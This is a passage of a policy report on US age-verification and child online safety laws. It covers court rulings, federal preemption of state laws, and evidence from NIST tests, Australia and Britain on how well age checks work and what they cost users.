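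### Appeals court rulings on social media laws

The Sixth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost*, decided on 18 June 2026, shows how divided judges are. The case concerns an Ohio law that requires social media companies to get a parent's consent before a child under 16 opens an account. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta, Google and TikTok, had persuaded a district court to block the law. On appeal, each of the three judges wrote a separate opinion.

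| Judge | Should strict scrutiny apply? | Does the law survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Clay | Yes | Yes |
| Alice Batchelder | Doubtful, but did not decide | Yes, because NetChoice had not proved enough to strike down the whole law |
| Kevin Ritz | Yes | No |

Ohio won by two votes to one. Two of the three judges, Clay and Ritz, applied strict scrutiny, and only Clay thought the law passed. Both considered the law content-based, partly because it exempts comment sections on established news sites and partly because its coverage can depend on content such as celebrities who appeal to children.

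Clay distinguished *Brown* by arguing that Ohio was trying to reduce the effects of using social media, such as lost sleep and depression, not to suppress any idea. He thought that involving parents would itself reduce those harms. Ritz replied that a parent consents only once, and the child can then use the site without further supervision. He quoted the district court, which compared the law to a library that bans children without a permission slip because some sections are for adults only.

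Calvert (2026), in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, criticises Clay for accepting weaker evidence than *Brown* demands. In *Brown*, the Supreme Court required a direct causal link between violent video games and harm to minors, but Clay accepted a "potentially significant connection". The criticism is sound, since Clay himself wrote that much of the available evidence establishes only correlation. NetChoice asked the appeals court to reconsider the decision, calling it "egregiously wrong", according to MediaPost's *NetChoice Seeks New Hearing On Ohio Social Media Law* (2026).

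Clay and Batchelder also held that NetChoice could not argue on behalf of its member companies' young users, because those companies profit from habits that Ohio considers harmful. The Fifth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion in the Mississippi case in 2025. The two circuits therefore disagree about who may defend minors' speech rights, which matters because few teenagers can afford a federal lawsuit.

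The argument continued after *Yost*, even within the same circuit, which also covers Tennessee. In late August an appeals court revived NetChoice's attempt to block Tennessee's parental consent law, according to MediaPost's *Tech Group Can Seek To Block Tennessee Social Media Law, Court Says* (2026).

States did better in the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida and Georgia. In October 2026 the court lifted an injunction against Florida's restrictions on children's use of social media, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*. It wrote that "Truth Social is just as likely as Instagram to be affected" (MediaPost, *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules*, 2026), which suggests that it saw the law as neutral about what people say. Dissenting at an earlier stage of the case, Judge Robin Rosenbaum had argued for strict scrutiny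 and written that the law "effectively prohibits many minors from speaking at all".

Georgia's law is closer to a general age verification mandate. It requires platforms to verify the age of every user, including adults, and requires a parent's permission for children under 16 to have accounts, according to MediaPost's *Court Lifts Block On Georgia Parental Consent Law* (2026). Law360's *11th Circ. Says Ga. Can Enforce Social Media Age Check Law* reports that the Eleventh Circuit lifted the injunction against the law on 15 October because NetChoice had not shown that it was likely to win. This is the best recent ruling for supporters of age checks outside pornography, but it concerned a preliminary injunction, so it did not settle whether the law is constitutional.

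The Ninth Circuit has also been cautious. In March 2026 it considered a California law that requires online platforms to estimate the ages of child users. It could not say "on the record before us" that the requirement was invalid on its face, according to Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice's California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026). The court threw out most of the injunction against the law, Reuters (2026) reported. In September 2025 it had also upheld a California law that bars personalised feeds for minors without a parent's consent, according to JURIST's *US federal court upholds California social media youth protection law* (2025). Minors can still use platforms under that law.

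States that lost in district court have taken the question to three more circuits. Louisiana (2026) asked the Fifth Circuit in March to decide which test applies to social media age checks after *Free Speech Coalition*. In the Eighth Circuit, Arkansas (2026) argues that its law should face intermediate scrutiny at most because it regulates conduct and is content-neutral. TechFreedom replies in the same case that the law must face strict scrutiny because it singles out the most important forums for young people's speech. An appeal over Virginia's time limits for minors on social media reached the Fourth Circuit in March.

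The appeals courts therefore disagree more about which legal test to apply than about whether states can enforce their laws for now. Most of their recent rulings have allowed enforcement, often because the challengers had not yet proved enough. District judges have been much more willing to strike such laws down.

### What the rulings mean for the federal proposals

Moving an age check from state law to federal law would not lower the constitutional standard. The First Amendment begins "Congress shall make no law" and binds the states only through the Fourteenth Amendment. *Reno* and *Ashcroft* both concerned acts of Congress. A federal statute could override state laws, but it would still have to respect users' speech rights. Congress could collect better evidence of harm than a single state could, although in *Brown* the Court refused to defer to a legislature's reading of disputed psychological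 studies.

#### Pornography sites

A court would almost certainly apply intermediate scrutiny to the SCREEN Act and uphold its basic age check. The House version uses the same one-third threshold as the Texas law and a very similar definition of the material covered. It also lets sites choose methods such as face estimation, so it may burden adults less than the Texas law.

Lawyers could still disagree about details the Supreme Court did not consider, such as the duty to take reasonable measures against circumvention. If the FTC read that duty as requiring sites to block all virtual private networks, adults who use them for security could argue that the rule burdens more speech than necessary.

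#### App stores

*Free Speech Coalition* does not justify the App Store Accountability Act, because the bill covers every app and Congress has no general power to keep minors from news, games or Bible apps. The bill's sponsors would have to argue instead that it is content-neutral. They have a better case than Texas did, since neither federal version includes the Texas law's exceptions for particular kinds of app. A court would therefore probably apply intermediate scrutiny. But a law's purpose can also make it content-based, so the sponsors' statements that the bill will shield children from harmful content could count against it.

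Even under the easier test, the bill could fail for burdening too much speech, because nearly every adult with a smartphone would have to prove their age. The judges in the Texas app store case have disagreed about whether such a law would pass that test.

The age check on adults also depends on the consent rule for minors, because the check's main purpose is to find out who needs a parent's permission. If a court struck down the consent rule, Thomas's argument could not justify the check, since the burden on adults would no longer be incidental to a valid restriction on minors.

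#### General platforms

The House's Kids Online Safety Act would be harder to challenge as an age verification law because it expressly does not require age checks. Challengers would have to show that it forces companies to check ages in practice. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argues that the KIDS Act's incentives for age verification threaten adults' and children's privacy and raise serious constitutional problems, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms* (2026). A judge might answer that a company can avoid age checks by giving all users the safer settings.

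The Congressional Research Service expects the level of scrutiny to vary by provision. Limits on infinite scrolling apply regardless of a post's content, so a court would probably use intermediate scrutiny, or might decide that the limits do not restrict speech. For restrictions on advertising, a court would probably use the form of intermediate scrutiny that applies to commercial speech. The rules on harms such as drugs and gambling are more likely to face strict scrutiny, because complying may require a platform to look at what users say.

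The Senate's duty of care raises the same difficulty. It applies to design features, but a recommendation system that promotes posts about extreme dieting is both a design feature and a choice about content. Supporters consider this a product defect, while opponents say the government would be telling a publisher what to recommend.

#### Companion chatbots

If a court treats a chatbot's replies as protected speech, it would probably apply strict scrutiny to the GUARD Act's ban and age checks, because the act defines a companion largely by what it says. The definition considers, for example, whether the chatbot expresses affection or presents itself as a fictional character. A chatbot that discusses the same problems as a companion, but without affection or a persona, might be exempt. The act's defenders could argue that it regulates a simulated relationship, which is a product feature and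 not an idea, although that relationship consists almost entirely of words.

They could also argue that a machine has no speech rights. That would not fully answer the challenge, because users have their own rights to speak and receive information, and the company may claim that designing a character is expression. The Supreme Court did not have to consider machine-written speech in *Free Speech Coalition* or *Brown*.

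The ban would be very hard to defend under strict scrutiny. It gives parents no choice, so its defenders could not use Clay's argument that involving parents makes children safer. The government would also have to explain why crisis notices, limits on use or parental consent would not be enough. The evidence that companions cause harm is still limited.

A narrower rule would be much more likely to survive a court challenge. Texas's definition of sexual material includes descriptions as well as pictures, so Thomas's reasoning could support age checks for a chatbot devoted to pornographic role-play, even one that produces only text, but it would not support them for a companion chatbot that talks about school and friendship.

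## What would happen to existing state laws

More than half the states already have an age verification law of some kind, so a federal mandate would overlap with rules companies must already follow. The federal bill's preemption clause would determine which state laws survived. The KIDS Act that the House passed would leave almost all of them in place. The App Store Accountability Act would override state app store laws and probably those on operating systems. The June 2026 offer could have overridden a handful of laws or dozens, depending on what the negotiators put in the package.

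### State age laws in late 2026

Laws on pornography sites are the most common. At least 27 states had one by September 2026, according to *State laws for adult content*, a list from AVPA, a trade group for companies that sell age checks. The Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade group, also counted 27 in June in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Age Verification*. Most of these laws apply to sites where at least a third of the material is pornographic. Kansas sets the threshold at a quarter of the webpages viewed in a calendar month. A site with a small but popular pornographic section could therefore have to check ages in Kansas but not in most other states. In several states, including Louisiana, Wyoming and Arizona, individuals can sue sites that don't comply.

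Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026) lists social media laws in 14 states as of June. Florida bars children under 14 from holding accounts and requires a parent's consent for 14- and 15-year-olds. Georgia's law, enforceable since October, requires platforms to verify every user's age. In June, courts were blocking laws in Arkansas, Colorado, Louisiana, Utah and Virginia, so a federal clause would override some rules that are not currently in force.

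Eight states also have design codes, which regulate how online services treat minors and their data. California's requires services to estimate the ages of child users. Vermont's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates a duty of care that covers foreseeable emotional distress and compulsive use.

Utah, Texas, Louisiana and Alabama have app store laws, but so far only Texas can enforce one. Alabama's takes effect on 1 January 2027, most of Utah's on 6 May and Louisiana's on 1 July. Utah's legislators removed the state's power to enforce its law, leaving only private lawsuits. Loeb & Loeb report that Apple and Google's trade group then agreed to drop its challenge. Utah and Alabama will require stores to check existing accounts, which Texas has not done in practice. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparing Enacted App Store Accountability Acts* (2026), Louisiana's law extends to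 apps downloaded onto connected devices.

At least three states have laws that work through the operating system. Under California's AB 1043, which takes effect in January 2027, someone enters an age at set-up. Colorado has passed a similar law. AVPA also lists a North Dakota law that took effect in August 2026. It requires device makers, operating systems and app stores to estimate the main user's age and send a signal to websites and apps, which must then keep minors away from mature content.

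The best-known chatbot law is California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires companion chatbot companies to disclose that the chatbot is a machine if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human, and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images and remind the user every three hours to take a break. The law does not require age checks. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

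A growing number of states have since restricted how chatbots interact with people, especially children, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in June 2026. In September, Governor Newsom signed another California bill on companion chatbots.

### What each clause would override

#### The June 2026 offer

Under the offer, states could not legislate on the "same subject matter addressed in the package", according to Blackburn's office in a Politico article that politicalnewsz1 reposted. The public has no other description of the offer. Biometric Update contrasts the offer's restriction with broader proposals to stop states from regulating AI model development.

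The package's subject could be described as "age verification", "app stores" or "children's safety online". The description also mentions no exceptions, such as one for lawsuits over injuries. Read literally, "legislating" might mean that states could keep their existing laws and lose only the power to pass new ones, though the child safety advocates who met White House officials did not understand it that way.

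#### The App Store Accountability Act

Section 9 of Senator Lee's Senate bill would bar states from maintaining or enforcing any law "related to the provisions of this Act". The only exceptions are contract law and tort law, which lets people sue over injuries, for example when a company is negligent. Representative James's House substitute repeats the clause almost word for word.

"Related to" is a broad phrase in American preemption law. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court read a federal ban on state laws "relating to" airline rates, routes or services to cover any state law with a connection to those subjects. States therefore could not use their general consumer protection laws against misleading fare advertisements. The Court accepted that some laws would have too remote a connection to be preempted, but a state app store law would be far from that limit. Section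 9 is therefore the closest written provision to the subject-matter preemption that Blackburn's office described.

The clause could also leave gaps in protection. In the U.S. House substitute, preemption and the duties on stores would begin 18 months after enactment, while the duties on app developers would begin after two years. For the six months in between, Texas could not enforce its own rules for developers, and the federal ones would not yet apply.

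A bigger gap could open if a court struck down the federal age checks as unconstitutional. Under both versions, the rest of the act stays in force if one part fails. Read literally, this could leave the ban on state laws in place without the federal duties it was meant to accompany. State laws of the same kind would probably be unconstitutional too, but a milder design, such as California's use of self-declared age, might have been lawful and would still be banned. A judge might avoid this result by deciding that Congress never meant the ban to apply on its own.

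#### The House KIDS Act

By contrast, Section 106 of the KIDS Act covers the rules for pornography sites. The U.S. House of Representatives text of 22 June overrides a state law "only to the extent that" the law conflicts with those rules. States may keep or pass laws that give minors "greater protection". A separate paragraph preserves state privacy and data security laws for both adults and minors.

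Illinois has no age verification law for pornography sites, but it requires companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face. Under the privacy exception, a site that used face scans to meet the federal mandate would still need that consent from visitors in Illinois.

The other titles with a clause on state law follow the same general approach, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The chatbot title's own clause also preserves more protective state laws. Politico notes that the bill leaves out the wider preemption of state AI laws that the technology industry wants.

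### Whether the KIDS Act overrides every state age law

*KIDS Act (H.R. 7757)*, from the Free Speech Coalition, the main trade group for pornography sites, states that the House bill "would preempt all US state age verification laws". However, the Congressional Research Service wrote on 3 August that the bill would set a "federal floor" on which states can build.

They are describing different versions of the bill. The coalition's page gives the bill's status as of 29 June, the day of the House vote, but it quotes a requirement that age checks be "reasonably designed to ensure accuracy". That wording appears in the March text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7757* (2026), but not in the matching section of the June text. The coalition seems to have updated the status on its page but not the summary.

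The March version of section 106 was much harsher on state laws. It barred any that required a covered pornography site to use age-check technology to keep out minors, even if the state law was stricter than the federal one. Nearly all of the 27 state laws would have lost most of their effect.

The March section would not have preempted all state age verification laws. It did not cover laws on app stores or operating systems, and it applied only to sites where more than a third of the material is pornographic, so Kansas could have kept enforcing its law against sites below that threshold. The March text also exempted statutes that create criminal penalties. Tennessee makes it a felony to violate its age verification law, so the state could have argued that its law was exempt.

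The Congressional Research Service is right about the bill the House passed. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which dislikes the bill's incentives for age checks, called its preemption "appropriately narrow", according to Crowell & Moring.

### Five state laws under the three clauses

The table below shows what would happen to one state law of each kind. The entries for the June 2026 offer are based on the most likely reading of the reports, which is that the package contained the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act and Lee's app store bill. The last column is based on the June text of the KIDS Act and the Congressional Research Service's account of the bill that passed.

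| State law | June 2026 offer: "same subject matter" | App Store Accountability Act: "related to" | House KIDS Act: conflicts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas, pornography sites (stricter than the federal one-third rule) | Uncertain: falls if the subject is age verification, survives if it is app stores | Probably survives: it regulates websites, not app stores | Survives: a site can obey both, and the lower threshold protects more minors |
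| Georgia, social media | Probably falls: the package covers minors' safety on social media | Uncertain: it also requires age checks and parental consent, but from platforms | Probably survives: a platform can obey both |
| Utah, app stores (parents can sue) | Falls: the package covers the same checks in the same stores | Falls, though parents might argue that their lawsuits count as tort law | Survives: the act has no rules for app stores |
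| California's AB 1043, operating systems | Probably falls: it also sends age signals to app developers | Probably falls, for the same reason | Survives: the act has no rules for operating systems |
| California's SB 243, companion chatbots (injured users can sue) | Uncertain: probably survives unless the package also covers chatbots | Probably survives: it regulates what chatbots do, not who may download them | Survives: a company can obey both |

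The Kansas law shows how a federal floor works. Suppose that pornography makes up 30% of both a site's material and its page views. The federal rule would not require the site to check ages, but Kansas would. The site could obey both laws by checking the ages of visitors from Kansas. Its lawyers might argue that Congress chose a one-third threshold precisely to exempt such sites, so a lower state threshold obstructs what Congress intended. The express protection for stricter state laws should defeat that argument.

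The House's Kids Online Safety Act says that it does not require platforms to verify ages. That does not bar Georgia from requiring it, though a platform might claim otherwise. The platform's better argument would be that checking every adult's age does not give minors greater protection. Georgia could answer that it cannot identify minors without checking everyone's age, and even without the savings language, a platform could obey both laws.

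Section 9 does not specify whether parents could still sue under Utah's app store law. A court would probably treat such a claim as part of that law and dismiss it, because the claim would rely on a duty the legislature created in 2025, not on the ordinary law of negligence. If a child were harmed through an app and her parents sued for negligence, the exception for tort law should protect the case, but it would be much harder to win because they would have to prove that the company's carelessness caused the harm.

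SB 243 is compatible with the House bill's chatbot title. Both require chatbot providers to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to suggest a break after three hours. SB 243 also creates a right to sue, which the House bill would not remove.

### Where a floor might still give way

The KIDS Act would protect some stricter state laws with less certainty than others. The June text lets a pornography site choose its own age-check technology. Louisiana's original law accepts only a digital ID card, government identification or transaction records such as a mortgage, so a site that relies on face estimation could comply with the June text and still violate Louisiana's law.

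The Supreme Court has overridden state law in that situation before. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal rules had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints. The Court held that an injured driver could not sue Honda under state law for leaving out an airbag, because a duty to install one would interfere with that choice. It ruled this way even though the federal statute preserved some state lawsuits.

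Louisiana would have a better defence than the driver did, because the KIDS Act expressly allows greater protection and the state could argue that checking documents keeps out more 17-year-olds than estimating age from a selfie. But it might have to prove that in court. If face estimation worked as well, Louisiana's shorter list of methods would burden adults without protecting minors any better.

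In *Oppose H.R. 7757* (2026), the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' association, objected more broadly to the March text. That version stated that its rules on harms to minors did not impose a duty of care, and it protected only minors whose age a company actually knew or deliberately ignored. The association argued that companies would claim that any state law with a duty of care or a stricter knowledge standard conflicted with the federal law. If they succeeded, negligence lawsuits would fail too, since negligence means breaching a duty of care.

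That argument goes further than the words allow. A disclaimer that one part of a federal law creates no duty of care does not settle whether state law creates one. The June rewrite also met much of the objection, because most titles now apply if a company should have known a user's age. It dropped the March text's separate clause against state rules on market research involving minors. But the duty-of-care disclaimer is still in the bill, so a company facing Vermont's new design code would probably try the argument.

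### Why a broader mandate displaces more state law

Adding federal rules has a limited effect on state law under a conflict clause, which preempts only the state rules that clash with federal ones. Under a subject-matter clause, each topic added to the package preempts a whole category of state law, so a broader federal mandate preempts more state law.

If the offer's "age verification requirements" had covered only pornography sites, they would have threatened the 27 state laws on those sites. If they came from Lee's bill, they threatened the four app store laws and probably the three on operating systems. Including the Kids Online Safety Act would also threaten the states' social media laws and design codes. Adding the GUARD Act would threaten SB 243 and the other state chatbot laws, unless the negotiators kept that act's clause preserving such laws.

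This put the advocates in an awkward position, because they stood to lose more state protections as they won more federal ones. According to the reposted Politico article, some of the advocates at the 8 June meeting pressed the White House to narrow its planned preemption.

A subject-matter clause would also apply even if the federal rule were weak. If Congress only required app stores to ask for a birthdate, the clause would override Texas's verification law as completely as it would under a strict federal mandate. Schweppe's condition that strong federal rules replace state rules on the same topics was meant to prevent this, but the bills in the offer would not have met it on every topic.

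Under Lee's bill, Texas would lose its mandatory age ratings and its check on a parent's legal authority, and Utah parents would lose their right to sue under the state's app store law. Vermont's attorney general might lose the power to enforce a state duty of care, which the one in the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act would replace. As introduced, that bill would let only the FTC enforce its duty of care, so nobody in Vermont could make a platform comply if the FTC did not act.

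The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act originally preserved states' authority to enforce strong protections, and the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison and bipartisan coalition oppose KIDS Act* (2026) praised it for this in May. After Blackburn put the act into a package with subject-matter preemption, states could have lost that authority through another part of the package.

Most states have no app store law, so children there would gain a federal protection without losing a state one. The losses would fall mainly on states that have already passed such laws and on any state that later wanted to go further than Congress.

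### The case for one national rule

Companies complain that there are many state laws and that they change often. Bloomberg Government's *Companies Face Influx of Conflicting Age Verification Laws* (2026) reported in January that state legislators had already proposed at least 18 new age verification laws that year. It described a "compliance nightmare" in which companies did not know which technologies regulators would accept. The Future of Privacy Forum, whose members include technology companies, says that companies that wait to comply risk penalties if a law survives in court, while those that act quickly may spend money on a system they later don't need.

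If nothing changes, a small company with a homework assistant would face different rules in Texas, Utah and California in the summer of 2027. In Texas, it would have to rate its app and respond to age bands that Apple or Google has verified. In Utah, parents may be able to sue it. In California, the phone would send an age band based on whatever someone typed at set-up. If a 15-year-old moved from California to Texas, the company could receive two different ages for the same user and would have to decide which to use.

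The argument for uniformity is strongest for app stores and operating systems. Apple and Google design these systems for the whole country, every developer has to connect to them, and a different technical standard in each state adds cost without necessarily protecting anyone. The argument is weaker for rules about how a service treats minors, because a platform can turn off autoplay for teenagers in one state and leave it on in another, or follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. Companies can fairly object that the second option would let the legislature of one large state set policy for people who never voted for it.

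A federal floor would not give companies the uniform rules they want. Pillsbury warns them not to expect a single national standard from the KIDS Act, because they would still have to follow stricter laws in states such as California, New York and Maryland. Only a ceiling or a broad subject-matter clause would make the rules uniform, and either would stop states from going further than Congress.

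The industry's own trade associations have also added to the uncertainty by challenging many of these laws, as they are entitled to do. The resulting injunctions and stays are one reason companies can't tell which rules apply.

### State attorneys general and legislators

State attorneys general have opposed broad preemption more consistently than any other group. In February 2026, 40 of them backed the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act and objected to the House version's expansive preemption clause, according to Kelley Drye's *40 State AGs Urge Congress to Adopt Senate KOSA Bill* (2026). On 26 May, 44 attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders opposing the KIDS Act, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition Opposes KIDS Act, H.R. 7757, Calls for Stronger Online Protections* (2026).

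Connecticut, Hawaii, Ohio and Tennessee led the May letter. Of the four states with app store laws, Alabama, Louisiana and Utah signed it and Texas did not, according to NAAG (2026). Jonathan Skrmetti, the Republican attorney general of Blackburn's state, argued that the bill would weaken states' ability to protect children and would shield large technology companies from accountability, according to a release from the Tennessee Attorney General (2026).

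In the letter, published by the Hawaii Attorney General (2026), the attorneys general pointed out that many states had passed "landmark legislation" on the harms the bill was meant to address and had sued some of the largest platforms. They also objected that the bill would let federal authorities intervene in their lawsuits. The attorneys general have an institutional interest in opposing preemption, because it reduces their power. But they also bring most of the cases, and their coalition is hard to dismiss as partisan because it includes both California and Alabama.

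The letter addressed the March text, and the House rewrote the preemption clauses four weeks later. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, still told Politico that the attorneys general's warning had "weighed heavily" on her decision to vote no in June. By then the revision had resolved most of their complaint about preemption, but their complaint about enforcement was still partly valid because a state must notify the FTC before it sues and give the agency a chance to intervene. The warning applied more strongly to the June 2026 offer, whose subject-matter test would have overridden stricter state laws that the revised House bill protects.

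Legislators are more divided, and some Republicans have been cautious about saying so. *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (Axios, March 2026) reported that lawmakers in several Republican-led states wanted to pass AI safety bills, partly out of concern for children, but feared angering the White House. Axios reported in April that the White House had written to Utah officials to oppose a Republican bill on AI transparency and children's safety, and had discussed bills in Nebraska and Tennessee with officials there. The administration had also said it would not target state laws that protect children, the Associated Press reported. Its opposition to the Utah bill shows that this promise may offer little protection to bills that cover both children and AI developers.

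States kept introducing AI bills despite the pressure. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and that Republicans were among the sponsors. Mary Edly-Allen, a Democratic state senator in Illinois who sponsored a bill on catastrophic AI risks, dismissed Trump's warning, saying of her state that "we're pretty independent".

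Virginia has been more hesitant about age checks. On 11 November 2026, a commission of state legislators declined to recommend an app store law for the coming year, All Virginia News reported. Members worried that children would get around the checks and that stores would collect sensitive data, and they wanted to see how Texas's law worked first. They also discussed requiring a parent's consent only for apps rated above the child's age band and apps with in-app purchases. A 16-year-old could then download a Bible app without a parent's consent, which she could not do under Lee's bill. If Congress passed Lee's bill with section 9 intact, Virginia could not try this narrower requirement.

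## How well age checks work and what they cost users

Virginia's legislators wanted to see results from Texas before copying its app store law, but most of the evidence comes from other kinds of age checks. Britain has required checks for online pornography since July 2025. Australia has barred under-16s from holding social media accounts since December 2025. Researchers have also tracked what happened after Louisiana and other states passed age-check laws for pornography sites. In all these places people moved to services that did not check ages, and nobody appears to have measured whether children were better off.

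### Face estimation in laboratory tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests facial age estimation software that companies submit voluntarily. It publishes the results in a running report, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (2024). The test photographs include police mugshots and visa pictures from US consular facilities in Mexico, according to NIST (2026).

One NIST test imitates the "Challenge 25" rule in shops, where staff ask anyone who looks under 25 to prove they are 18. NIST runs the software on people close to 17 and counts how often it fails to flag them for another check (Biometric Update, *Regula tops NIST facial age estimation benchmark in first appearance*). In 2024 the error rate ranged from 4.7% to 35.3% (Biometric Update, *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*). By May 2026 the best product, from Dermalog, had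 an error rate of 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point (Biometric Update, *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*). Neither the App Store Accountability Act nor the House SCREEN Act sets a maximum error rate, so a company could choose one of the less accurate products.

Accuracy also varies with sex and origin. Entrust's software wrongly put 12.8% of men and 6.0% of women below the age threshold, so men were about twice as likely to face a second check. In February, the lowest average error for South Asian women was 2.5 years, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. Another company, Innovatrics, had only reduced its average error for East African men and women to below 3.5 years by May.

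These results come from still photographs of people who were not trying to fool the software. In 2025, users reportedly got past face checks on Reddit and Discord with images of an adult character from a video game. Sites can reduce that risk with liveness detection, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera.

### Adults turned away and teenagers let in

A site can allow for errors by setting its threshold above 18, but it will then turn away more adults. Suppose a site uses software as accurate as Dermalog's, and 100,000 people aged 17 and a million adults try to enter. There are 20,000 adults of each age from 18 to 67.

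With a threshold of 25, NIST's rate of 1.7% means the software admits 1,700 of the teenagers, or between 700 and 2,700 given the margin of error. The estimates for other thresholds assume that the software's guesses follow a bell curve centred on each person's true age. On that curve, 1.7% of guesses lie more than 2.12 standard deviations above the average. The threshold is eight years above the teenagers' age, so one standard deviation is 8 ÷ 2.12, or about 3.8 years. The same curve then gives the share of people at each age whom the software would misclassify at any threshold.

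| Threshold | 17-year-olds admitted, of 100,000 | Adults turned away or sent to another check, of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 40,000 | 35,000 |
| 21 | 14,000 | 77,000 |
| 25 | 1,700 | 151,000 |

Raising the threshold from 18 to 25 keeps out about 38,000 more teenagers and turns away about 115,000 more adults, or three for each teenager. The step from 21 to 25 turns away almost six more adults for each additional teenager it keeps out.

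The House SCREEN Act's "more likely than not" standard might let a site set the threshold at 18. This software would then admit two in five 17-year-olds. It would admit a smaller share of younger children, because they look less like adults.

The extra checks fall mostly on young adults. At a threshold of 25, the software flags 97% of 18-year-olds. Only about 60% of Americans that age have a driving licence, according to the Congressional Research Service. Of the 20,000 people aged 18 in this example, nearly 8,000 would therefore need a passport or some other record to get in.

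### Australia's trial and its under-16 rule

Australia commissioned a trial of more than 60 technologies from 48 companies, according to the Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*. The final report, *Age Assurance Technology Trial*, concluded that companies could check ages in Australia "privately, efficiently and effectively", but made no policy recommendations.

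During the Age Assurance Technology Trial, the broadcaster ABC reported that face scans estimated age to within 18 months only 85% of the time, and that some software had judged teenagers to be in their 20s and 30s, according to *Trial reveals flaws in tech intended to enforce Australian social media ban*. The trial's *Part D*, which covers age estimation, acknowledges that accuracy varied in poor conditions and that the under-representation of Indigenous people remained a problem.

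The trial's final report found no significant evidence that error rates differed by skin tone. But a Guardian analysis of the trial's data found that the software was less accurate for people of Indigenous or south-east Asian background, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. Both findings can be true, because people with similar skin tones can have different ancestry. The Free Speech Union of Australia, a campaign group, objects that the trial had only one peer reviewer, whom the trial team appointed.

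Australia's under-16 social media rule took effect on 10 December 2025. The regulator, eSafety, found that more than eight in ten Australian teenagers were still using social media three months later. Most children aged 10 to 15 used it as often as before, and their parents knew less about it (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Most Australian Teens Still on Social Media Three Months After Under-16 Ban*, 2026). The share of children with accounts fell from 52% to 42% (Deccan Chronicle, *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media 3 Months After*, 2026). eSafety surveyed more than 4,000 people as part of a two-year study (The News International, *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban*, 2026).

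Some of this use may be lawful, because the rule applies to accounts and children can watch some videos without an account. But eSafety mainly blamed the platforms' weak checks, and an independent test supports that explanation. Testers who had helped design Australia's system opened 50 accounts and gave their age as 16, the youngest the rule allows. *Australia’s under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that nine of the ten platforms never asked for proof of age.

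Australia's experience shows that platforms may not use the available technology even when the law requires them to keep children out. For American lawmakers, this makes enforcement as important as the choice of method. Australia's experience provides little evidence about how well a rigorous check would work.

The same survey tested the worry that children who lost social media might turn to AI chatbots instead. Holt (2026) reports in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* that the survey found "no statistically significant change" in children's use of AI chatbots. This was a weak test because most children had kept using social media.

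### Britain since July 2025

Britain's Online Safety Act requires pornography sites to use age checks that are "highly effective" at identifying children. Social media services that allow pornography or material on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders must use such checks to keep children from it. The regulator, Ofcom, used its legal powers to get data from 32 services. They completed more than 69 million checks between July and December 2025, up from 3 million in the previous six months, according to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026). Ofcom chose the services, and they do not represent the whole industry.

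#### Pornography sites

Daily visits to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third after the checks began. That estimate doesn't separate children from adults, and it misses people who connected to a VPN before browsing.

Some visitors went to sites without checks, one of which grew from nearly 10,000 daily visitors to about 25,000. Ofcom's *Online safety industry bulletin March 2026* (2026) reported that 77 of the 100 most popular pornography sites had age checks at the end of January 2026. By June only 64 did, because sites without checks were becoming more popular. Ofcom had opened investigations into 88 adult sites, and 73% of them had since added checks or blocked British users. Enforcement can work on individual sites, but new ones keep taking their place.

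Ofcom also tracked the devices of a panel of 8- to 14-year-olds between October 2025 and March 2026, and found that 8% visited a pornography site in a month. Half of those children visited only sites with age checks. Almost nine in ten visits lasted under 30 seconds, which suggests that many children met a check and left. The other half visited sites that showed pornography without any check.

Five of the children who visited pornography sites had also done so in an earlier round of the study, before the checks. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight. But one, a 14-year-old boy who had visited only Pornhub in the first round, visited 25 sites in the second. Five children are too few to estimate how common either response is, but they show that a check can reduce visits to one site without keeping a determined child from pornography.

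Search engines made it easy for British users to find pornography without an age check. In Ofcom's tests in May 2026, a third of first-page Google results for general pornography searches led to sites that neither checked ages nor blocked British users. In June, just over half of first-page Bing results did.

#### VPNs and other ways round

Estimated daily users of VPN apps rose from 1.2 million before the checks to 2.2 million, but the data do not record users' ages or reasons. In a March 2026 survey, a quarter of 11- to 17-year-olds said they had used a VPN in the previous six months, but only 5% had done so to reach material or features meant for older people. The true figure may be higher, because children may not admit this to a researcher.

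Children can also borrow an adult's account or ask an adult to take the check for them. Among 13- to 17-year-olds, 16% said they knew how to get around a strong age check and 5% said they had done it in the past year.

#### Dating apps and social media

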